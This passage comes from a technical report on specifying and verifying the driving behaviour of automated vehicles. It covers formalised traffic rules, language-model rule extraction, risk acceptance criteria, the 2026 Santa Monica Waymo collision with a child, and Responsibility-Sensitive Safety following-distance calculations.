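Following the law more closely could also ease the trade-off. According to the legal analysis, the driver must approach at moderate speed and stop *if necessary*. The example's only two manoeuvre options are to stop or to continue at the desired speed, so its rules omit the duty to approach at moderate speed. A car that slowed down for anyone near the crossing, and stopped only when the person moved towards the road, would need less certainty about what that person intends. Developers could add this as a third option or lower the desired speed near crossings.

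Rule 3 still requires a valid crossing, so the repair would not have helped the pedestrian in Tempe, a limit that the two scenarios do not show.

### Consistency and correctness

In the third step, developers verify the specification. The reasoner can prove that it is consistent, meaning that its statements do not contradict each other. For example, one rule might require the car to stop for a pedestrian in a certain zone while another requires it never to stop there. If the ontology also stated that a car cannot do both, the reasoner would report the conflict. This check becomes more useful as the rules become too numerous for anyone to keep in mind.

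But the rules that led the car into the pedestrian in scenario B were consistent too. To prove that a specification is *correct*, developers would also have to show that it is complete. Salem and colleagues explain that developers cannot do this for traffic, which is an open environment. In terms of Zave and Jackson's formula, the reasoner derives what follows from the domain knowledge K and the specification S, but it has no access to the world and so cannot check whether K is true. It cannot detect that "near" covers too small an area or that somebody forgot to enter the pedestrian.

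Salem and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2022 with a different second scenario, in which a parked car hid part of the pavement. Their ontology had no concept of a hidden area. The reasoner could not detect the omission because it can find logical errors but not missing knowledge, so people had to check every scenario.

To help them do so, the 2024 paper introduces a diagram called a Causal Behavior Graph. Each fact is a node, and arrows show how facts lead to other facts and finally to a manoeuvre. The group found it useful in discussions with legal experts, who could follow the chain without reading code. The group also drew the same content for systems engineers as a sequence diagram in SysML, a standard modelling language. This diagram fits in with the engineers' other models but doesn't show which fact caused which.

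Salem and colleagues conclude that documenting the assumptions helped them both to find the insufficiency and to treat it. The example gives stronger support for treating it than for finding it. Once the car had hit the pedestrian in scenario B, the chain of rules led directly to the faulty condition. But the group chose scenario B themselves rather than deriving it from the method, and they did not compare their results with those of engineers who worked in another way. A team that never thought of a pedestrian beside the crossing could document every rule and still miss the flaw, although it would have a clearly worded assumption to question.

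It is also uncertain how well the method would work for a whole city. The study covers two scenarios and part of one country's traffic law. It leaves out other sources of stakeholder needs, such as ethical guidelines, and uses verbal descriptions without distances or speeds. The group modelled each scene by hand and had to sort out redundant conclusions that the reasoner produced. Even for a single crossing, developers would have 72 combinations to consider if they distinguished three positions of the pedestrian, three postures, adults from children, a visible from a hidden blue sign, and a clear from an obstructed view. Many of these would probably lead to the same behaviour, but somebody would have to establish which. Nobody has yet reported a test of the method at that scale or in the development of an actual vehicle.

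### The case for translating the law directly

Other researchers skip the separate record of scenarios and assumptions and translate traffic rules directly into formal logic. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff treat the rules in legal texts as requirements and argue that a vehicle cannot be responsible for a collision if somebody can prove that it always satisfies them. They translated some of the motorway rules in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

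Many later projects use temporal logic, which can express the order and timing of events. A simplified rule for the zebra crossing might look like this:

**G (crossing ahead ∧ pedestrian wants to cross → F≤t car stands still)**

The symbol G means "at all times", the arrow means "implies", and F≤t means "at some moment within the next *t* seconds". A computer can check a planned or recorded drive against such a formula. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) translates motorway rules from the StVO, the Vienna Convention and court decisions into such formulas. The later *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) does the same for German intersections and evaluates the rules on recordings of real traffic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) covers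 dual carriageways and uses a public dataset.

Another advantage of temporal logic is that some versions can measure how clearly a vehicle satisfies or violates a rule, as the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) points out. This helps with duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where falling short by a few centimetres differs from almost touching the vehicle ahead. Other formalisms can serve the same purpose. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) proposes a machine-readable highway code based on timed automata, which are models that move between states under time limits.

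The example formula also shows why Salem and colleagues object to translating the law directly into formulas, since it includes no justification for the value of *t* or for the measurements that count as "wants to cross". They add that ISO 21448 explicitly requires developers to make their specification traceable, which is difficult if the assumptions exist only inside formulas. They also cite German legal scholars who question whether such translations are valid.

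The researchers whom Salem and colleagues criticise know that the law is vague. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, first write a rule with abstract terms such as "safe distance", then define each term in physical quantities. This at least gives each vague term a definition that a critic can find and dispute. Rizaldi's team also included members of a research centre for robot law at the University of Würzburg. Salem and colleagues accept that Maierhofer's group links each formal rule to its legal source, but object that the link does not record what the translators assumed about particular scenarios.

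Westhofen and colleagues, whose work Salem and colleagues put in the same category, come close to agreeing with their critics. They describe the goal of development as implementing "some valid interpretation of the relevant legal concepts", which implies that more than one interpretation can be valid. Salem and colleagues adopted this idea for their own method.

The two sides disagree mainly over how much of their interpretation of the law to write down. Salem's group has the better argument here, because scenario B shows how a seemingly harmless definition can cause a collision. But the group has avoided the hardest part of the task, since its rules contain no times or distances and it has never had to state how many metres "near" is. In 2022 it defended its simpler logic against Rizaldi and Althoff by arguing that people can follow it more easily. A real car needs numbers, however, and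 a developer who supplies them will face the same choices as the researchers who write formulas. Salem's group suggests combining its method with temporal logic for more detailed scenarios.

The argument about liability is weaker, because a proof that a car obeys the formal rules is only as good as the rules, and the car in scenario B obeyed all of them. In *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Botham and Ellims (2020) ask more broadly whether a vehicle that follows the rules of the road is always operating safely among human drivers, and they show how hard it is to define even the word "lane" in terms a human would understand.

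One compromise is to put a structured language between the law and the logic. Irvine and colleagues, whose work Salem's group draws on, proposed one for the rules of the road in 2023. It restricts how people may phrase a rule but still reads like ordinary language, so a lawyer can compare each term with the original text. Section 26 might become "When a pedestrian recognisably wants to use a crossing, the vehicle shall let the pedestrian cross." This sentence separates the condition from the action and makes it easy to see that "recognisably" still needs a definition. A computer cannot fully check the sentence until someone provides one.

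### Rule extraction by language models

All these methods require a lot of expert work. According to Manas and colleagues, translating an entire traffic code is so laborious that researchers usually start with a small part of it, such as the rules for motorways. Laws also change, and every jurisdiction has its own. Several groups have therefore tried to use large language models for the translation.

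An early example, TR2MTL, uses GPT-4 and other models to convert rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, with people reviewing the results (*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, 2025). *SafeAuto* (2025) applies GPT-4o to the California Driver Handbook. The model first rewrites each rule as a sentence of the form "When [conditions], you should/should not [action]", with room for exceptions, and then translates the sentence into logic. It is instructed to disregard actions such as checking mirrors and anything "non-quantifiable". Omitting mirrors makes sense for a car with sensors on all sides. But the model also has to classify other duties as quantifiable or not, and it might drop a vague duty of care towards pedestrians.

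Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, come closest to what Salem's group wants. They asked GPT-4.1, now an older model, to translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Following their prompt, the model identifies who must do what under which conditions, lists the unstated assumptions behind the rule ("implicit facts"), describes the scene, and only then writes the code with a short explanation.

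For a rule that forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane, the model listed the implicit fact that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic. This is true of the road in that rule but not of others in the same set of 20, where the line separates two lanes in the same direction or marks the edge of the carriageway. Because the model wrote the assumption down, a reader can notice where it fails. The code for this rule also includes the oncoming lane as a condition, so the assumption is not applied unnoticed to other roads.

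With this prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With two simpler prompts that included worked examples, it translated 12 correctly from ordinary English and 11 from a controlled form of English. These differences are small for a sample of 20, and they don't suggest that controlled English made the task easier.

All three prompts failed on a rule that drivers must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, because the model did not capture why the narrow lane mattered. They also all failed on the only rule about pedestrians, which allows someone crossing such a road to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. Like the crossing intention in section 26, this rule concerns what one road user may expect of another.

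The model also left vague terms undefined. For example, it would write "safe distance" as a condition without specifying the distance. Zin and colleagues consider this faithful to the law but of limited use in a car, and they expect human experts will still have to validate the rules. A newer model would probably make fewer logical mistakes. It could also propose a number for the safe distance, but a human would have to justify this added assumption, which might be harder to notice if the model stated the number confidently.

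On a larger scale, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, using a catalogue of 227 scenario features. Given a scenario, their system retrieves every provision whose conditions are all present, and a language model turns these provisions into things the car must or must not do. They tested the system on 896 combinations of features from a Chinese collection of traffic scenarios and compared the results with requirements people had derived by hand. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement in wording, the system scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions. The best of the other methods they tried scored 0.36 and 0.39.

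This is a large improvement and goes far beyond two scenarios. But a word-matching score does not show whether the missing part of a requirement was trivial or essential to safety. The retrieval step could also reproduce the error in scenario B. The system would not retrieve a provision with the condition "pedestrian at crosswalk" if the scene label placed the pedestrian on the pavement just before the crosswalk.

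Jian and colleagues also used their system at a national competition in China to monitor 20 automated driving systems from research institutions, which drove on real roads among simulated road users. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic and pedestrians at marked crosswalks, and experts confirmed the violations. Jian and colleagues suspect that many driving systems represent other road users mainly as physical objects, without representing who has priority. If they are right, a more precise definition of "near" would not help these systems, because they might locate a pedestrian at a crossing accurately and still contain no requirement to let her go first.

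## A child hidden behind parked cars: how much caution to specify

Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an automated vehicle's sensors cannot yet detect a pedestrian, unlike in the zebra crossing example, where the car could detect her but had a faulty rule. The vehicle drives along a straight inner-city street with one lane in each direction and a row of parked vehicles at the side. A pedestrian is about to step into the road from between two of them. The ODD includes pedestrians and stationary vehicles, so the scene is within the conditions for which the developers designed the car.

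However, the specification does not include the concept of an occluded area, a part of the scene that an object hides from the sensors. Salem's group had found the same omission in its own ontology in 2022. A car built to such a specification treats the gap between the parked vehicles as empty until somebody appears in it, so it does not slow down for a child who might be hidden there.

### From the hazard to the training data

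Nolte and colleagues assume two stakeholder needs. The vehicle must obey the traffic code, and its net risk must be lower than that of human drivers in comparable conditions. Their analysis then leads from the hazard to a requirement for training data:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, could be injured |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car follows its lane too fast to brake in time |
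| Hazardous event | The car collides with the pedestrian |
| Safety goal | Prevent collisions with vulnerable road users |
| Specification insufficiency | The specification omits occluded areas that can contain pedestrians |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian is in an occluded area |
| Behavioural competency | The car can respond to occluded vulnerable road users |
| Data requirement | The training data must contain labelled occluded areas |

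The first four steps do not depend on the cause. A failed brake or a short-range sensor could lead to the same collision, so developers can analyse the hazard once and then look separately for malfunctions, performance insufficiencies and specification insufficiencies.

A behavioural competency is an ability the vehicle needs to behave as specified, together with a standard of performance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, lists "Responding to vulnerable road users" as one. Nolte and colleagues add only the word "occluded". The last step applies if the car uses machine learning to perceive its surroundings and make decisions. A team that skipped this step could collect a very large dataset in which every pedestrian is in plain view.

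The case study calls the hazardous speed "inadequate" without giving a number, so someone still has to choose one. Because the safety goal allows no exceptions, a car that followed it literally would have to crawl past every parked van.

### What a lower speed prevents and what it costs

A car's stopping distance has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

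**distance = v·t + v²/2a**

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Suppose a person appears 12 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the car travels 4.2 metres before it brakes and 4.3 metres while braking, so it stops after about 8.5 metres, well short of the person. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it travels 6.9 metres before it brakes. It slows only to 10.6 m/s over the remaining 5.1 metres, so it hits the person at about 38 km/h.

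The highest speed that still avoids contact follows from setting the stopping distance equal to the available distance d and solving for v:

**v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)**

For 12 metres, this gives about 37 km/h. A car going only slightly faster, at 40 km/h, would hit the person at about 16 km/h.

The time lost depends on how close to the car the developers expect people to appear:

| Person appears at | Highest speed without contact | Extra time per kilometre, compared with 50 km/h |
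|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 37 km/h | about 25 s |
| 6 m | 24 km/h | about 80 s |
| 3 m | 14 km/h | about 180 s |

Slowing from 50 to 37 km/h beside a 200-metre row of parked vehicles adds about five seconds, which few passengers would notice. Planning for a person who appears 3 metres ahead adds more than half a minute over the same stretch and delays the drivers behind by as much. The table could continue to ever shorter distances, because someone can always step out closer to the bumper. Any specification that lets the car move past hidden areas therefore leaves some risk of hitting a person.

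The permitted speed also depends on assumptions about the car and the road. If a wet surface limits braking to 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within 12 metres falls from 37 to 31 km/h. On a dry road, it is only 23 km/h for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react. If developers wrote "37 km/h beside parked vehicles" into the specification without recording t, a and d, nobody could tell when the number was no longer valid.

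### The Risk Management Core

The formula leaves out how often people step out from hidden places and how much risk is acceptable. In the Risk Management Core, a process Salem and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers are asked to state both.

The proposal responds to a weakness in ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions. Under that standard, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well the driver or others could still prevent harm. The ratings determine an integrity level, which determines the measures the engineers must take. But the standard does not state how much risk each measure removes or how much may remain. Long experience with ordinary cars made up for this, but nobody has comparable experience with ADS.

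The Risk Management Core defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It separates the *initial risk*, before any safety measures, from the *residual risk* after them. It also accounts for a measure's *integrity*, the probability that the measure works when needed. For example, a measure that removes 90 per cent of a risk when it works, but works only 95 per cent of the time, removes 85.5 per cent overall. A measure can also create new risks, as when a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there.

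Developers need three inputs: knowledge of what causes accidents, a catalogue of scenarios, and criteria for acceptable risk. They then go through three steps:

1. **Risk analysis.** They look for hazardous events in the scenarios, record them in a hazard log, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.
2. **Risk evaluation.** They compare the estimated risk with the accepted risk.
3. **Risk treatment.** If the estimate is too high, they set safety goals and specify measures to achieve them, then repeat the analysis.

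To apply this to a behaviour specification, Salem and colleagues use two sets. T contains the target behaviour, which is what the specification tells the car to do, and H contains hazardous behaviour. The overlap, T ∩ H, is behaviour that is both specified and hazardous, such as driving past parked vehicles at 50 km/h because no rule says otherwise. The rest of H consists of hazardous departures from the specification, such as failing to stop because the car did not detect a pedestrian. The specification is acceptable when

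**risk from T ∩ H + risk from the rest of H < accepted risk.**

Developers first reduce the risk from T ∩ H, since better sensors would not help a car that is doing what its specification requires. They then look for cases where the car departs from the improved specification. If a measure is too expensive or technically impossible, they can restrict the ODD instead, perhaps by keeping the cars away from school streets during drop-off.

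### A risk estimate for the zebra crossing

Salem and colleagues demonstrate the process on the zebra crossing from the previous section, where under the initial rules the car could hit a pedestrian who stepped into the road just before the stripes. This time, they estimate how much risk the flaw creates.

The group imagines 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, each running 22 hours a day, or about 8 million operating hours a year in total. It assumes that each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks a year, and that one in 3,000 of these encounters ends in a fatal collision instead. The fleet would then kill one pedestrian a year, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

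The group bases the accepted risk on a German ethics commission's "positive risk balance", which requires automated driving to carry less risk than human driving. Berlin recorded one pedestrian death at a crosswalk between 2006 and 2011. The city's drivers cover about 8.6 billion kilometres a year (the printed figure is 8.6 million, but the paper's result requires billions) at an average of 24 km/h. This gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, so the imagined fleet is about 270 times as dangerous as human drivers.

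One death in six years is very little data, and the true human rate could plausibly be five times higher. Even then, the vans would be about 50 times worse. The figures for the vans are more uncertain, because the group made them up to illustrate the method and does not present them as a valid estimate.

The group then sets the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users at crosswalks, and adds a requirement that the car detect pedestrians' crossing intentions "reliably". The car must infer these from the traffic context as well as the pedestrian's position. With this change, the specified behaviour no longer causes the collision in either scenario.

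The word "reliably" is surprisingly vague given the group's calculations. The process calls for each safety requirement to state how much risk it must remove and with what integrity. The group's own figures give a limit that an engineer could test against. If missed intentions were the only remaining cause of death, the new function could fail in no more than about one in 270 of the cases that would otherwise be fatal. The group also does not estimate the risk from departures, such as failing to detect the pedestrian at all.

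### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Risk Management Core takes the acceptance criteria as an input, and Salem and colleagues leave society to negotiate them. They list several candidates besides the positive risk balance, including the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", but find no agreement on how to apply them to automated driving. Legal requirements to state acceptance criteria do not determine what the criteria should be.

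Even the apparently simple rule "safer than human drivers" doesn't specify which drivers or which streets to compare. The benchmark could be the average for all motorists, including drunk and distracted ones, or only for sober and attentive ones. The comparison could cover a whole city or just the streets around schools. A robotaxi fleet could be safer than human drivers across a city because it never drives drunk, yet more dangerous to children at a school gate. Developers who measured only average deaths per hour of driving would miss this.

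The process also requires developers to weigh different kinds of risk, such as a few deaths against many minor injuries. Salem and colleagues only outline this step. They cite the ethics commission's view that nobody may offset victims against one another, and they leave open how society should handle combinations of risks.

The process also depends on its scenario catalogue, and will assign no risk to hidden pedestrians if the catalogue contains none. Salem and colleagues exclude the risk of an incomplete catalogue from their calculation, although they expect a systematic record to make gaps easier to notice.

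### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a stopped vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had no driver or passengers. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the most detailed public account, which is preliminary.

At about 8:30 a.m., the robotaxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and driven north. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth, moved to its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

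The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo had both earlier described the SUV as double-parked. The difference matters when writing a rule, because a requirement to slow down beside *parked* vehicles might not apply to a queue of traffic. A requirement based on occluded areas would cover both.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its system.

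If the human and the car brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², a human who starts braking about a quarter of a second later than the car would account for the difference between 14 and 6 mph. Such a delay is plausible, and at such short distances it makes a large difference to the impact. But the blog post neither names the model nor gives its assumptions about reaction time and braking.

A deeper problem is that "this same situation" appears to include the speed of 17 mph. If so, the model compares how quickly the car and a human react after the child appears, but leaves out whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly. There was reason to drive more slowly, because it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation.

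A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph gives 15² = 225. If the child had appeared at the same distance, a car doing 15 mph that reacted and braked in the same way would therefore have stopped just short of her, whatever the reaction time and braking force. However, Waymo's speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have met the child at a different point in her run. If the car's reaction time was 0.5 seconds, even the slower-reacting human driver implied by Waymo's figure would have avoided contact from about 13 mph.

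The 15 mph figure is the speed limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. Beyond the zone, the limit rises to 25 mph. In a local news report, *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton argued that the car had probably been over the limit moments earlier. That is possible but unproven, because the car had just turned out of a junction with a stop sign and could have accelerated from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the zone.

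With the braking and reaction time assumed above, a car driving at the legal 25 mph would have hit the child at more than 20 mph, which supports part of Waymo's case. The child had also crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to preliminary police information in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). But children near a school often do that, so developers should expect it.

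### A gap, a trade-off or an unavoidable crash

Some evidence suggests that the collision resulted from a flaw in the specification. Waymo claimed that the car behaved as expected, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). A copy of the company's crash report, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the car as within its ODD. Nobody has reported a malfunction or late detection. If the car should have been going more slowly, it most likely was not because its developers had not required it to.

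Even so, Waymo's specification may not have had the gap in Nolte and colleagues' example. The car was well below the 25-mph limit, perhaps because it was already allowing for hidden pedestrians or because it was still accelerating after the turn. Waymo may have considered this kind of collision and accepted a small risk of a low-speed impact. That would make 17 mph a debatable trade-off rather than an oversight. Perhaps no reasonable speed would prevent every such crash.

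NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the children, and expects to examine the system's "intended behavior" in and near school zones. It later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and how they detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions but not the answers.

The NTSB was still investigating in early September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and has announced no outcome.

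### Whether learned driving needs a written specification

Some developers might hope to avoid choosing a speed by training a neural network on recordings of careful drivers. The network could learn to slow down near a school without anyone defining an occluded area. This approach has an advantage because people respond to many cues they would struggle to list. A rule for parked vehicles might fail in a queue of traffic, whereas a network trained on enough school drop-offs might slow down in both cases.

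Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning does not remove the original problem. In the occlusion example, developers may overlook hidden pedestrians when they collect data, just as they may when they write rules. Their call to document assumptions and keep checking them therefore applies to both approaches.

Learned components add further difficulties because their outputs can be unstable, as Burton and colleagues warned, and engineers cannot follow how billions of parameters produce a result. Both are reasons for more analysis, and Nolte and colleagues regard traditional engineering rigour as necessary for safe AI-based systems.

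The main guidance for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024. It covers systems containing models that make predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", and it sets out processes for developing these models and monitoring them in service. It assumes that developers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and written the resulting requirements, so a team with only a trained network would not be ready to apply it.

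ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to derive requirements for a model or its data from a vehicle-level requirement. Nolte and colleagues offer their example as a first step and acknowledge that no comprehensive method exists. It is particularly hard to translate a goal such as "prevent collisions with hidden pedestrians" into a pass mark for one component. A detector that finds 99 per cent of pedestrians might still miss many of those half hidden behind a van.

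Their reply is more convincing about how to evaluate a learned system than about how to build one. Some networks convert sensor data directly into steering and braking, and might not use a label such as "occluded area". The developers could still test the car against the written requirement that it stop without contact when a person appears 12 metres ahead from behind a parked vehicle. On a dry road, with the reaction time and braking assumed above, a network that had learned to pass parked vehicles at 50 km/h would fail this test.

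A network trained on human driving also copies the trade-offs that people make. If most drivers in the recordings pass parked cars at 50 km/h and nobody steps out, the network learns that 50 km/h is normal. The recordings do not show whether those drivers had judged the risk acceptable or had simply been lucky. A developer with only such a network would struggle to answer NHTSA's question about intended behaviour, because it could demonstrate what the car does near a school but would have no statement of what the car is supposed to do there.

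## How far to stay behind the car ahead: assumptions written as numbers

How far a car must stay behind another vehicle depends on its own speed, reaction time and brakes. It also depends on how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, which developers can only assume. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses this assumption as a number and builds a proof of safety on it. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

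RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. It starts from five common-sense rules, the first being not to hit anyone from behind. No car can avoid every collision, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop others from driving into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the automated car never causes a collision.

### The distance, term by term

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as anyone expects it to. The car behind needs a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes to a stop. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two cars do not collide:

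**d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)**

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

In this example, two cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

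| Term | What it covers | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel during the response time at the original speed | 10.0 |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel because the rear car is accelerating | 0.4 |
| (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) | The rear car's braking distance from its new speed | 57.8 |
| − v_f²/(2·b_max) | The front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use | −25.0 |
| **d** | **Safe distance** | **43.2** |

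Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters. The last column gives how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this distance.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 m | 2.2 s | 1,500 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m | 2.4 s | 1,350 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m | 3.4 s | 980 |
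| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m | 1.2 s | 2,500 |

The rear car's braking has the largest effect on the distance across realistic values. The rear car's acceleration adds more than the 0.4 metres in the second term, because it also raises the speed from which the car must brake. Without the acceleration, the distance would be 35 metres.

### What the proof covers

The proof has two steps. The first shows that if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. The second is an induction over time. Before a collision, the gap must fall below the safe distance, which requires the rear car to respond. Within ρ seconds, it starts braking at b_min or harder and continues until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, so each safe period leads to another. *Slow Down, Move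 Over* (2023) proved the absence of collisions in this same-lane case with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

In Zave and Jackson's formula, the rule about distance and braking is the specification S, and the chosen numbers belong to the domain knowledge K. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and that the rear car cannot determine the true value.

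Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² when the developers assumed 8. If the rear car accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it will hit the front car at about 23 km/h. But if it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it will stop with 28 metres to spare. A wrong value for b_max could go unnoticed through years of driving on dry roads, because the rear car's good brakes would make up for it. The error would matter when the brakes or the road were poor, which makes it a multiple-point insufficiency in ISO's sense.

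Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a further condition in the proof. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 3 m/s². The formula then gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs much less road to stop. But the front car slows down while the rear car is still responding, so the rear car needs a gap of about 1.7 metres to avoid a collision. Koopman and colleagues added a second equation for such cases. Intel, which was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of the three researchers.

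### What caution costs

A developer could set b_max so high that no real car would exceed it. In the extreme case, the automated car would treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. By the figures above, the lane would carry about a third fewer cars than with a b_max of 8 m/s².

The developer's choice of b_max is therefore a trade-off between caution and traffic flow, but the number is still an assumption, because the choice does not affect how hard the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, since these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others.

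Large gaps also attract other drivers. If a 5-metre car enters the middle of a 43-metre gap at the same speed, it leaves 19 metres in front of it and 19 metres behind it, and the automated car has to slow down to restore its distance. In dense traffic this could happen repeatedly, and the cars behind would have to slow down each time.

Many drivers keep less distance than the rules require. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's open dataset and found that just over half of drivers strictly followed a safety-distance rule, while the rest deviated from it to some extent. This supports the worry about cut-ins, but it doesn't show that the shorter distances are safe.

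RSS may be more cautious than necessary. *ScenePilot* (2026) argues that, in near misses, RSS can overestimate the distance needed to avoid a collision because it assumes a worst-case response and weak braking. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, which uses car-following data from Shanghai, also calls the original distance overly conservative. It tests a modified version that replaces the maximum acceleration in the formula. This is a promising first change because an automated car can measure its own acceleration instead of assuming the maximum.

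### A standard that leaves the values open

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), addresses such assumptions. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum that developers must assume about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) explains that these assumptions concern how pedestrians and cyclists move, as well as vehicles. The aim is to make automated vehicles safer without restricting them unnecessarily.

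The standard requires developers to consider how hard the car in front may brake, but it does not set a value. Salem and colleagues point out that it leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine its assumptions and does not specify how these should depend on the ODD. Two developers could both follow the standard but assume maximum braking of 6 and 10 m/s² for the same front car, which would give following distances of 35 and 48 metres in the example. The standard also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

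The standard now has a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, which describes how to choose values for a given scenario, update them as it unfolds and validate them. IEEE has also approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which its working group lists as pending publication. According to IEEE's status report of February 2024, the group drafted the amendment to cover more scenarios and types of road user.

Published braking values vary widely. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) collects figures including about 2.0 m/s² for "reasonable foreseeable" braking, 3.0 m/s² for everyday driving on an inner-city ring road, and 6.0 to 6.5 m/s² for emergencies. A figure that suits one purpose can be dangerous in another. In the example, the formula would require no gap if a developer entered 2.0 m/s² as the front car's hardest braking, but about 100 metres if they entered it as the rear car's weakest braking.

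Better values could come from recorded traffic. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the method in IEEE 2846 to a public dataset and extracted numerical limits on how road users move. Elli (2021) presented a way to calibrate RSS itself, using three hours of recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. The procedure finds values that bring the RSS distance as close as possible to the distances people kept in safe situations, then cross-checks them against safety-critical situations, in which a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or more.

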